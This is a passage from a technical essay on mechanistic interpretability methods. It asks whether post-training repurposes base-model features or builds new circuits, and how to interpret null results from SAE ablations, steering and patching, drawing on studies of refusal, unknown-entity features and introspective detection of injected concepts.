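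A base model seldom refuses, so the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests mostly reflects harmfulness. A chat model refuses the harmful requests, so the same difference reflects both harmfulness and refusal. On this reading, the base model already represents harmfulness, and training adds or greatly strengthens a separate representation of the decision to refuse. This explanation fits the results above, but none of these studies tested it by tracking both representations through training.

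### Known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues studied a behaviour very close to the invented example, in which a model declines to answer questions about things it doesn't recognise. They used SAEs for base Gemma 2 to find features, then tested those features in the chat version.

They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the model for facts about each one. An entity counted as known if the model gave at least two correct facts and unknown if every answer was wrong. They left out the cases in between. For each feature $j$ and type of entity $t$, they compared the share of unknown entities on which the feature was active with the share of known ones, and scored the feature by its worst result across the four types:

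$$s_j = \min_t\big(p^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - p^{\text{known}}_{j,t}\big)$$

Using the worst result rules out features that respond only to, say, unusual song titles. The researchers also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best remaining features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Joordan" and on "Wilson Brown", an invented player with an ordinary name, so it doesn't respond only to misspellings. The unknown-entity features were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

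In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, adding the direction of the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% on 100 questions about unknown entities, and made the model refuse to answer about a famous basketball player. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced its refusals. The removal result is stronger evidence, because the steering was strong enough to push the model outside its normal range. Together, the results are good evidence that the chat model's refusals depend on a direction that already tracked unknown entities before the model learned to refuse.

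Ferrando and colleagues conclude that training repurposed an existing mechanism. But their refusal tests don't include the base model, so they don't show that the feature was idle there. Adding the feature to the base model might already have made "I don't know" more likely. In terms of the formula above, they measured the gap in feature strength in the base model, but the feature's effect on refusals only in the chat model.

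The feature may also have had another role before training. When a model recalls a fact, some attention heads in later layers move information from the entity's name to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found that steering with the unknown-entity feature reduces these heads' attention to the name. If the base model works in the same way, the feature helps to stop it from retrieving facts about unknown entities. The feature would then be idle only in producing "I don't know" answers, and training would have added that second use.

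### A behaviour that appears with preference training

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies a behaviour whose mechanism seems to come in large part from post-training. The researchers tell a model that they may inject a "thought" into its activations, then ask whether it detects one. In half of the trials, they steer the model with the direction for a concept such as bread, and in the other half they do nothing. To get the direction, they take the model's activation on "Tell me about bread" and subtract its average activation on similar prompts about 100 other words. The behaviour they study is whether the model can tell the two kinds of trial apart.

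The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 38% of trials with one and in none without. The base model reported one in 39.5–41.7% of trials with an injection, at strengths up to 4, and in 42.3% of trials without. The base model therefore lacks the behaviour, but this is not a floor effect, because its rate of positive reports had room to rise or fall.

Prompt format is unlikely to explain the difference between the two models. The researchers gave the base model a plain-text dialogue. When they gave the tuned model plain text instead of its template, it reported injections less often than usual, but still made no false reports.

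To find out when the behaviour appears, the researchers tested checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B. The base model often reported an injection whether or not there was one. After supervised fine-tuning, false reports were still common and discrimination was −11.5 percentage points, meaning that the model reported an injection *less* often when there was one. The negative value may be partly an artefact of the scoring, because the judge counted incoherent answers as failures to detect, and injections can make answers incoherent. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), reduced false reports to nearly zero and raised discrimination to 9.8 points, so the behaviour appeared before the final stage, reinforcement learning.

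DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$). It minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

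The researchers then trained the supervised OLMo checkpoint themselves in several ways, each time on the same 5,000 pairs from a general preference dataset. They used LoRA, which learns small changes to the weight matrices.

| Training | Discrimination (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None (supervised checkpoint) | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
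| DPO with preferred and rejected answers randomly swapped | +0.6 |
| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 |
| Supervised training on preferred answers | −13.5 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the checkpoint | −15.6 |
| Supervised training on rejected answers | −16.2 |

Supervised training on good answers alone left discrimination negative. The exact form of DPO doesn't matter much, since another loss that contrasts two answers worked equally well. The model seems to need a consistent contrast between better and worse answers. No single subject in the data was essential, and training on mathematics alone gave +7.8 points.

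The results with randomly swapped pairs complicate this account. Swapping removed any consistent preference, yet discrimination rose by 12 points, almost half of the 26-point gain from standard DPO. It rose only to about zero, so this model still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. But part of the apparent gain from DPO may come from removing whatever made discrimination negative in the supervised model.

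DPO also worked on the OLMo base model without prior supervised training, giving +8.4 points. In base Gemma, the best of three $\beta$ settings gave only +4.6 points, against +38.2 for Google's tuned model. Preference training on this data therefore accounts for little of the behaviour in the model whose internal mechanism the researchers studied most closely.

### Is the circuit missing from the base model?

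The researchers traced the behaviour in tuned Gemma to features they call gates and evidence carriers. They found these with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. Gates promote the model's default answer, "No". Most are strongest when there is no injection, and weaken when the researchers steer in either direction along a concept. The hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers strengthen with the injection and suppress the gates. When enough of them do this, the model stops giving its default answer.

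In trials with an injection, resetting the top 200 gates to their values from trials without one lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from trials with an injection into trials without one raised false reports to as much as 25.1%. By comparison, ablating or patching the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had almost no effect. The gates are therefore necessary for much of the behaviour and partly sufficient for it.

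The claim that this circuit is absent from the base model rests on two further comparisons. In one, the researchers replaced or patched the output of each layer's components. The MLP at layer 45 stood out in the tuned model. Replacing its output with the average from runs without an injection lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. No component had a meaningful effect in the base model.

This null result is less informative than it seems, for the same reason as patching in the invented base model. The base model reports an injection about equally often whether or not there is one, so even a patch that carried over the entire effect of an injection would have changed the reporting rate by less than 3 points. The result does count against the possibility that a single component strongly promotes detection while others cancel its effect.

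The other comparison is more informative because it doesn't depend on the model's answers. The researchers plotted the strength of three gates against the strength of the injection. In the tuned model, each plot was an upside-down V peaking at zero injection. In the base model, this shape was much weaker for the two gates at layer 45 and absent for the one at layer 50. These gates therefore respond far less to injections in the base model.

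It may still be too strong to say that the whole circuit is absent from the base model. To compare the same features in both models, the researchers applied transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained on the tuned model to the base model as well. If the base model had a similar mechanism along other directions, these transcoders could easily miss it. The gates may also have existed before post-training. The texts that activate the most important one contain phrases such as "can't say no" and "a resounding NO", which are common in the web text that base models learn to predict. Post-training may have built new connections that suppress an existing feature for "no" when something disturbs the activations.

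### What separates reuse from new construction

Training can reuse a quantity the base model already computes, by changing when it is active or what depends on it, or it can construct a new computation that the base model lacks. Both can happen together, as they may have with the gates, so it is more useful to ask whether each part of a mechanism is reused or new than to classify the whole behaviour.

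The choice of dictionary can bias the answer. Ferrando and colleagues and Galichin and colleagues used SAEs trained on base models. These SAEs can describe a trained model only in terms of features the base model had, which favours finding that training reused existing features. The introspection study used transcoders from the tuned model, which makes new features easier to find. A dictionary trained on both models at once is fairer to both explanations. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work that used this method and found features specific to the tuned model, including ones for apologies and tool use.

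Patching between models doesn't require a dictionary. Du and colleagues asked models whether statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" were true or false. They copied activations from the base model's run on a true statement into the post-trained model's run on a false one. This almost always moved the answer towards "TRUE", so the post-trained model could still use the base model's representation. Copying from the post-trained model into the base model often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that training preserved the old representations of facts and added new ones. The same method could show whether a trained model still responds to the base model's representation of a made-up name.

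The size of the change needed to produce the behaviour is also evidence about whether post-training built the circuit. In tuned Gemma, the researchers trained a single vector to improve the reporting of injections and added it at layer 29 on every input. It raised detection by about 75 points on concepts it hadn't been trained on, without adding false reports. The vector is the same whether or not there is an injection, so it can't distinguish the two cases by itself, and the model must already have contained most of what it needed to do so. If a similar vector made the base model good at distinguishing them, that would be strong evidence against the claim that post-training built the circuit.

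A more flexible training method would give weaker evidence about what was in the model before. The introspection study cites work by Rivera and Africa (2026), in which LoRA training taught models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy. LoRA changes the model's weights, so it can build new connections as well as use old ones. If a few thousand examples taught the invented base model to say "I don't know" only about made-up people, this would show that the model can learn the distinction quickly. To find out whether the model learned it through the feature found earlier, the researcher would have to test that feature again in the trained model.

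## How should a null result be read?

Suppose the researcher ablates the made-up-name feature in the post-trained model, and the rate of "I don't know" hardly changes. The feature may play no part in the behaviour, or it may play a part that the test was unlikely to detect. A null result is evidence against a causal role only to the extent that the test would have detected one.

### How much a null result should change a belief

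Power is the probability that a test gives a positive result if the effect exists. The false-positive rate is the probability that it gives one if the effect doesn't exist. If $p$ is the probability the researcher gave to the effect beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a null result:

$$P(\text{effect} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{p\,(1 - \text{power})}{p\,(1 - \text{power}) + (1 - p)(1 - \text{false-positive rate})}$$

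With 90% power, a 5% false-positive rate and a prior of 50%, the probability that the effect exists despite a null result is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475), or about 10%. If the power is 5%, the same as the false-positive rate, a null result is equally likely with or without the effect, so the probability stays at 50%.

The second case is what happens at a floor, where the search for a reduction returns a null whatever the feature does.

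A test's power depends on the size of the effect. The post-trained model answers "I don't know" to 80% of questions about made-up people. The table shows how likely a standard test with 200 questions is to detect falls of various sizes in this rate, treating the answers before and after ablation as independent samples.

| Fall caused by the ablation | Power | Probability of such a fall after a null (50% before) |
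|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 22% | 45% |
| 10 points | 64% | 27% |
| 20 points | 99% | 1% |

Each row compares a fall of the listed size with no effect. The same null nearly rules out a fall of 20 points but provides very little evidence about a fall of 5. The conclusion also depends on how likely the effect seemed before the test. Someone who was 80% sure of the effect should still give it a probability of about 30% after a null from a test with 90% power.

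Researchers can estimate power before they run the test. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) reports simulated power estimates of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.86 for three models in a study of whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. The last estimate was below the target of 0.90, and Eftekharizadeh went ahead with that model but reported the shortfall.

### Why a high p-value is not evidence of no effect

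A p-value of 0.6 means that results at least this far from zero would be common if the effect were zero, but they might be just as common if the effect were large. A confidence interval is more useful because it shows which effect sizes fit the data.

Suppose ablation lowers the rate of "I don't know" from 80% to 78%. With 200 questions, the p-value is 0.62 and the 95% interval for the change runs from −10 to +6 points. With 2,000 questions and the same rates, the p-value is 0.12 and the interval runs from −4.5 to +0.5. The larger experiment has the lower p-value but is much better evidence that the feature matters little, because its interval excludes drops of more than 4.5 points.

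Equivalence testing formalizes this. The researcher first chooses a margin $X$, the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data reject both an increase of $X$ or more and a decrease of $X$ or more. The data reject both at the 5% level if the 90% interval lies entirely between $-X$ and $+X$. With a margin of 5 points, the experiment with 200 questions fails (−8.7 to +4.7) and the one with 2,000 passes (−4.1 to +0.1). Only the second supports the claim that ablating the feature changes the rate by less than 5 points.

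Eftekharizadeh used a similar check, with a margin of 0.10, on the control directions in the explanation study. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations seldom mentioned the cue. Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction for the option named in the cue, removed it from the activations at the end of the question, and measured the effect on the first token of the explanation. The effect was scaled so that 1 equals the shift from actually changing the cue.

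In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the direction had an average effect of 0.0000, with a 95% interval from −0.0029 to +0.0030. The average effect of this edit is therefore at most about 0.3% of the effect of changing the cue, which is more informative than reporting "not significant". In Qwen3-8B, a related edit had an effect of about 0.0001 with an interval that excluded zero, so the effect was statistically significant but too small to matter.

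Eftekharizadeh's rule is that a negative result supports only the verdict "not established". This is right for the broad question of whether explanations draw on the cue, because the cue could act through another direction or layer. This study used the layer where the direction best predicted the cue, which may be where the model represents the cue most literally rather than where it uses it. But the rule is too cautious for the narrower question of whether this edit changes this output. The interval for Qwen3-1.7B is good evidence that the edit has almost no effect on average.

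### Other components may do the same job

An ablation can have little effect because other parts of the model also produce the behaviour. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that patching and ablation measure different things in that case.

The theorem concerns a model that chooses between answers A and B by the sign of a score, to which several components each add a contribution. Let $f_i(x)$ be the strength of component $i$ on input $x$, and $w_i$ its effect on the score per unit of strength. Patching the component from input $x_A$ into input $x_B$ changes the score by

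$$w_i\,\big(f_i(x_A) - f_i(x_B)\big)$$

while deleting it changes the score by

$$-\,w_i\, f_i(x_B)$$

The effect of patching a component depends on how much its activation differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on its activation on one of them. The size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

Khemais gives a construction that works for two or more components. With three, each component adds +1 to the score on $x_A$ and −0.5 on $x_B$, and a constant adds +0.5 on both.

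| Edit to the run on $x_B$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | B |
| Delete one component | −0.5 | B |
| Patch one component from $x_A$ | +0.5 | A |
| Delete all three | +0.5 | A |

Patching any one component flips the answer, but deleting any one of them doesn't. A researcher who deleted the components one at a time and looked only at the answers would get three null results and might dismiss all three components. But the score did move, from −1.0 to −0.5, so the researcher would have found the effect with a finer measure.

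Redundancy is harder to spot when the rest of the model reacts to the ablation, because the score might then hardly change. Khemais cites earlier work on language models in which later layers changed their behaviour to compensate for a missing attention layer. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that deleting one component doesn't affect the others.

Khemais also found a gap between the two methods in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list, where some queries disguised the item to look up. Patching the output of the first MLP layer flipped 85% of the answers. After Khemais ablated the weights feeding that output, the model still got 57% of the affected type of query right. The ablation had a partial effect, not a null one, but on its own it would have made the layer look much less important.

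Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Many Are My Names* when looking for features that distinguish the default assistant character of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B from roles the model plays. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to, though they give no figures. They suggest two reasons. An SAE may split one concept across several features, so the others remain after the ablation. The model may also hold the same information at several tokens and recover it from a position the ablation didn't touch.

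Danilov and colleagues used steering because it can show an effect even where redundancy would hide it from ablation. But if they also used steering to identify which behaviour a feature was tied to, the null ablation results may have been correct, because steering can work through a path the model seldom uses. Of 50 random directions at each of three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% changed the text consistently enough to pass their filter for steering effects. Some of the real features made the model revert to its assistant character, which no random direction did, so those features' effects are harder to dismiss.

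### Signal outside the SAE's features

A feature may also capture only part of the model's information about a category, with the rest in the SAE's reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. The cleaner form of ablation described at the start leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged, so later layers can still use any information about the category that it contains.

A good reconstruction doesn't exclude this. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), SAEs trained on Pythia models accounted for 93–99% of the variance in the activations, which is high. Suppose an SAE misses 5%. If made-up and real names are equally common and their average activations are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the difference between them contributes $\Delta^2/4$ to the variance. Taking the total variance as 1, a difference with

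$$\frac{\Delta^2}{4} = 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad \Delta \approx 0.45$$

could fit entirely in the missing part. That is almost half the typical distance of an activation from the overall average. It is an extreme case, because the category would have to account for all of the error, but much smaller differences could be enough to drive a behaviour. Rare categories are the most likely to be missing from the features, as Korznikov and colleagues' artificial activations showed.

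The researcher can test this explanation by patching $\varepsilon$ alone between a question about a made-up person and one about a real person. If that changes the output, the features don't contain the whole signal.

### Interventions that don't intervene

Sometimes the ablation or steering did not happen as the researcher intended. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) documents two examples in a toy network trained on 32 known features with 8 dimensions to store them. The network dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22. Because the true features are known, Bal could check whether SAE features that resemble them also have the right effects.

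The first example came from a bug. Bal matched SAE features to true features by the size of their cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, so a match could point in the opposite direction. The steering code did not correct for this. In a test case with an opposite match, steering pushed the output down when it should have pushed it up. The network's last step replaces negative values with zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. With the sign corrected, the effect was positive. Bal caught the mistake only because the test case had an answer known in advance.

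In the second example, the code was correct, but most of the ablated features were already inactive. Using a deliberately poor SAE, Bal ablated the best match for each of the 22 features the network had kept, and 17 of the ablations had an effect of exactly zero. None of those 17 SAE features was active on any of 500 samples containing the true feature, so ablating them changed nothing. Only one of the 17 had passed the usual similarity threshold of 0.90, although the abstract describes all of them as having passed. In a later rerun, 3 of the 18 that passed were inactive in this way, and so were 2 of 22 in a good SAE.

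Those last two had similarity above 0.999. In each case, the toy network stored two true features in opposite directions along the same line, and the SAE learned a single feature for that line, which was active for one true feature and silent for the other. Ablating the SAE feature had no effect on the second true feature, but steering in the negative direction still controlled it.

A zero effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the feature was active where the researcher ablated it. In the invented example, the made-up-name feature might be active on "Florence Einstein" but inactive at the end of the question. Ablating it only at the last token would then have no effect, even if the model relied on the feature at the name.

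Removing a direction that doesn't come from an SAE can also change the activation very little, because it removes only the part of the activation that lies along that direction. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured how much each edit changed the activation. This is a useful check on any null result, though faulty code can also produce convincing non-zero results, as Huang's misplaced zeroing did.

### Outputs too coarse to register a change

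An edit can change the model's probabilities without changing its text. Models often generate text greedily, always choosing the most probable token. Suppose the only two options are "Vienna" and "I" (the start of "I don't know"), and the logit of "Vienna" is 1.0 higher. "Vienna" then has a probability of 73%. If an ablation reduces the gap to 0.1, the probability falls to 52%, but the model still writes "Vienna". If no later token changes either, the answer is identical to the one the model gives without the ablation.

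Eftekharizadeh scored the written explanation separately from the probabilities of its first token. An edit that never changes which token is most probable leaves the explanation identical, so the explanation score is exactly zero. Eftekharizadeh doesn't count such zeros as evidence that the edit had no effect, and claims equivalence only from the probabilities.

Eftekharizadeh rules out increasing the strength of an edit until the text changes, because this amounts to searching for a positive result. It would also answer a different question, since a large enough edit will change the text of almost any model.

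A modest edit usually leaves the output text unchanged. But almost any real change to an activation alters later calculations at least slightly, so if the effect on every logit is exactly 0.0, the edit probably never reached the output.

### Null and positive controls in Pythia

A positive control can show whether a test is able to detect an effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* ran positive and matched controls on next-token prediction in base models. Base models do this all the time, so the floor effect is not an issue.

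The study trained SAEs at two layers of Pythia-160M and two of Pythia-410M, using text from Wikipedia. It labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active. It then took the 150 features with the strongest association in each of the four settings, 600 in all, and ablated them on text that had played no part in the labelling. For a feature labelled with token $C$, the measure was

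$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{standard error}}$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in prediction loss where $C$ comes next, and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the increase everywhere else. The ablation supported the label if $\Delta L_C$ was positive and $S$ was above 1.96. A feature that harmed all predictions equally would not pass.

Each selected feature had three matched controls, which were features from the same layer with similar activity but a different label. The study tested these controls on the selected feature's token. It excluded another 191 features because their token was too rare in the test text. For 118 of them, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", which came from a single article. The study excluded four more because they had no suitable control, which left 405.

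Ablation supported 45% of these features and 0.5% of the matched controls. The 95% interval for the difference is 29 to 58 percentage points. So a strong association between a feature and a token is informative about the feature's effect, but more than half of these features still gave a null result.

The study ran a positive control for each feature to find out whether the test had missed real effects. It computed the gradient of the labelled token's logit, which is the direction that raises that logit fastest. Removing this direction should harm predictions of the token more than other predictions.

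| Setting | Features supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

In the two Pythia-160M settings together, the test detected 90% of the positive controls and supported an effect for 40% of the features. If the test detects real feature effects as reliably as it detects the controls, a null result in these settings should lower a 50% prior probability of an effect to about 9%. On the same assumption, about 45% of the features (0.40 / 0.90) would have a real effect, so missed effects would account for only a small part of the nulls.

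These figures are probably optimistic, because a direction chosen for its influence on a token should be easier to detect than an ordinary feature. The study acknowledges that it also used the same score to decide which settings had valid positive controls and to count how many the test detected.

The positive controls failed in Pythia-410M. At layer 8, 93% of them harmed the labelled token *less* than other tokens. Removing the gradient direction didn't have its intended effect, so the test's power there is unknown and it is hard to say how much a null should count. The failure doesn't show that the test was insensitive, because the test supported 42% of the ordinary features in the same setting.

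The study also tried the opposite edit, activating each feature where it was normally inactive to see whether that helped predict the labelled token. This supported 65% of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that ablation hadn't supported, so 70% passed at least one of the two tests. Redundancy could explain the 100 features, since adding a signal can have an effect even when removing one copy of it doesn't. But the activation test may also be easier to pass. It had no matched controls to show how often unrelated features would pass, and it wasn't part of the original plan. The 70% is therefore weaker evidence than the 45% that ablation supported.

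The 45% also depends on some later choices. The study fixed its analysis plan before its first run with matched controls, and that run supported 46% of features and 7% of controls. It then changed how it assigned labels, carried out the ablation, computed the standard error and chose controls. Counting the features with rare tokens as unsupported, instead of leaving them out, would lower the figure from 45% to 31%. The gap between features and matched controls was large in both analyses, but the exact share of nulls is less certain.

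### A null result on introspection in Gemma 3 4B

An independent researcher's experiment on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B shows how much a null result can leave unresolved. The task was like the one in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, in which a model reports whether someone has injected a concept into its activations. The researcher picked out 11 SAE features at layer 22 that were much stronger in trials where the model detected an injection than in trials where it missed one. The features' labels concerned self-monitoring, emotional language and hedging.

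The researcher then injected concepts at layer 20 while setting all 11 features to zero at layer 22. The model reported an injection in 75% of 80 trials, compared with 70% without the ablation (p = 0.66). The researcher concluded that the features accompany detection but don't cause it.

The confidence interval depends on the number of trials without ablation, which the researcher doesn't give alongside the result. If there were 40 such trials with 28 detections, the p-value matches the reported 0.66, and the 95% interval for the change in detection is −12 to +22 percentage points. With 80 trials, the interval would be −9 to +19. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the trials used only four concepts and so were not fully independent.

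The experiment is good evidence that the ablation didn't lower detection by much more than 12 points, but it doesn't show that the effect was negligible. An equivalence test with a margin of 10 points would fail because the 90% interval runs from −9 to +19.

A fall of 12 points would also be large for this model. It reported an injection in 70% of trials with one and 48.9% of trials without one, a difference of only about 21 points. If the false positive rate stayed the same, a 12-point fall in detection would remove more than half of the model's ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart.

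The researcher didn't measure false positives under ablation, and they may have changed, so discrimination under ablation is unknown. With detection at 75%, if the ablation had raised false positives to 75% as well, discrimination would have fallen to zero, and the features would have been necessary for all of it. If the ablation had instead lowered false positives to 30%, discrimination would have more than doubled, to 45 points.

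A second test makes it harder to conclude that the features have no causal role. When the researcher set them to their usual detection values without injecting anything, the model reported an injection in 35% of trials, compared with the normal 48.9% (p = 0.024). The researcher took this as evidence that the features can't produce a false detection. But setting them did have an effect, since reports fell by about 14 points when they were expected to rise. The features may make the model more cautious about reporting an injection, which would fit the labels about hedging. If so, removing them could increase reports both with and without an injection. Or the edit may simply have disturbed the model, and matched controls could have shown whether this happened.

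The other explanations for a null apply here too. The researcher edited only the last token, so information at earlier tokens remained. The edit also left the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Eleven features may also be too few. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reset 200 features to get a large fall in detection, though in a larger model, Gemma 3 27B.

The researcher's explanation remains possible, because the 11 features came from comparing trials where the model reported an injection with trials where it didn't, which is a good way to find features that respond to the report itself. The researcher also acknowledges that the SAE covered only one layer and that the mechanism may be spread over many features. But the ablation shows only that removing these features at one layer and one token didn't greatly reduce how often the model reported a real injection, which is a narrower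 conclusion than "not causal".

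## What experiment would give an informative answer?

The most informative experiment uses two versions of the same model, one without the behaviour and one with it. In the invented example, the researcher would ablate the made-up-name feature in both the base model and the post-trained model, then compare the effects. The base model's null result means little alone, but it is a useful baseline for the post-trained model's result.

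### Measuring discrimination first

The first step is to compare how often the base model answers "I don't know" to matched questions about made-up and real people. If both rates are 2%, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±2.7 percentage points with 200 questions per group and about ±1.2 with 1,000. A researcher who has decided beforehand that a difference under 2 points doesn't matter would need the larger set.

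Checking one answer per question can miss something the model does only some of the time. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning, when always choosing the most probable token, and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers per problem from the earlier version, it solved all 29 at least once. A single sample was right 23.5% of the time, too often for lucky guesses at a number. In the invented example, the researcher should sample several answers to each question and compare the logits as well.

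If neither the rates nor the logits differ, the researcher should switch to a distinction the model does make or look for a model that has the behaviour.

### Finding a model that has the behaviour

Released checkpoints from the model's own post-training are the best choice where they exist, as they do for the OLMo models in the introspection study. These checkpoints acquired the behaviour through ordinary training, and they were trained from the base model, so a direction found in either model can be tried in the other. But post-training changes many things at once.

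Researchers can also train the behaviour into the model themselves and change little else, though the mechanism may then be artificial. Using an unrelated model that already has the behaviour is easiest, but it rules out a before-and-after comparison. Separately trained models don't share a coordinate system, so the base model's feature has no obvious counterpart in the other model.

Whichever model the researcher chooses, the next step is to measure discrimination again. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) recommends this for "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to show a behaviour. The paper compares how often the response occurs on matched prompts with and without the triggering condition.

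### Comparing the effect before and after training

Let $E$ be the change in the contrast between made-up and real people when the researcher ablates the feature, and $K$ the change under a matched control. The quantity of interest is

$$D = \big(E_{\text{trained}} - K_{\text{trained}}\big) - \big(E_{\text{base}} - K_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The invented models might give these results, where the contrast is again a difference in logits:

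| | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast without an edit | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Contrast with the feature ablated | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Contrast with the control ablated | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| Effect of the feature ($E$) | −2.8 | −0.1 |
| Effect of the control ($K$) | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Net effect ($E - K$) | −2.6 | −0.1 |

So $D$ is −2.6 − (−0.1) = −2.5. Training raised the contrast by 4.9, and about half of that increase depends on the feature.

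If the ablation had instead lowered the base model's contrast from 0.1 to −2.5, the net effect would be −2.6 in both models and $D$ would be zero. That would mean the feature already promoted "I don't know" for made-up people before training, but some other component cancelled its effect until training removed the cancellation. The post-trained model's results would be the same in both cases, so only ablating the feature in the base model can distinguish them.

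The base model's null is a useful baseline only because the comparison uses logits, which avoid the floor effect.

The researcher should also calculate a confidence interval for $D$ itself, because finding a significant effect after training but not before doesn't show that the two effects differ. Suppose the net effect is −0.5 ± 0.4 in the trained model and −0.3 ± 0.4 in the base model. Only the first interval excludes zero, but if the errors are independent, the difference is −0.2 ± 0.6, which is compatible with no change.

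The same formula works for steering, which helps to show whether training changed the feature's effect or only when the feature is active.

Du, Tang and colleagues carried out part of this design. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths with reinforcement learning, found the features that training had strengthened, and added those features' directions to the starting model. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so it wasn't a base model in the usual sense.

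| | Before training | Before training, steered | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Required format used | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Random directions didn't produce the same peak. The share of correct answers, counted in any format, changed only modestly, so steering mostly reproduced the formatting that training had taught. The steered scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best of several steering strengths. The researchers ran the ablation in the trained model, where removing a small set of arithmetic features substantially lowered accuracy and removing matched controls had almost no effect. Repeating that ablation in the starting model would have shown whether those features already mattered before training.

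### Keeping the feature the same

The comparison assumes that the researcher edits the same feature in both models. One common way to follow features through training is to fit a new SAE at each checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's SAE. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) takes this approach, on the grounds that activations change gradually between checkpoints. But a feature may change from one SAE to the next because the model changed or because the SAE had more training.

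*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous release of data and code, separates the two causes. It retrains the base model's SAE by the usual recipe on activations from the base model itself. The model hasn't changed, so any movement of the features must come from retraining. For a common type of SAE at layer 18, retraining alone apparently reproduces 95.1% of the drift seen during real fine-tuning, or 91.3% after correcting for features that stayed frozen. If that reading of the figures is right, less than a tenth of the apparent drift can be attributed to changes in the model.

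These figures come from one base model and one set of school maths problems. The repeated runs vary only the fitting of the SAE, so the share could be different if the model were fine-tuned again.

Large movements from retraining are plausible because an SAE's directions can keep changing long after training seems finished. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer for modular arithmetic. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, but SAEs with different random seeds kept growing more alike for over 1,000 epochs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that with limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while directions from different seeds are barely more similar than random ones.

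The simplest solution is to fit the SAE once and freeze it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) argues, correctly, that any change in a frozen SAE's features must then reflect a change in the model, but the change may be that the SAE now describes the activations less well. *SAEPO* (2026) gives some reassurance. It ran Qwen3-1.7B-Base on identical texts before and after reinforcement learning, and 94.3–97.1% of the 1,000 most frequently active features stayed in the top 1,000. However, a feature for made-up names would probably be rare, and agreement among the most common features is weak evidence about a rare one.

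Du, Tang and colleagues trained a single SAE on activations pooled from the starting model and all its later checkpoints, then froze it. This keeps each direction fixed without favouring the starting model's features. If a researcher needs to refit the SAE, adding the null step takes little extra work. Stage-wise diffing, a method described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, addresses a related problem by fine-tuning the SAE separately on the new data and on the new model, which helps to separate their effects.

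### Matching the size of the disturbance

Even with a fixed direction, the edit may differ in size between the two models. Ablating a feature to zero subtracts a vector whose length is proportional to the feature's strength. If training raised the feature's strength on made-up names from 0.2 to 10, the edit is 50 times larger in the trained model and might do more damage for that reason alone. The control therefore has to match the size of the edit in each model separately.

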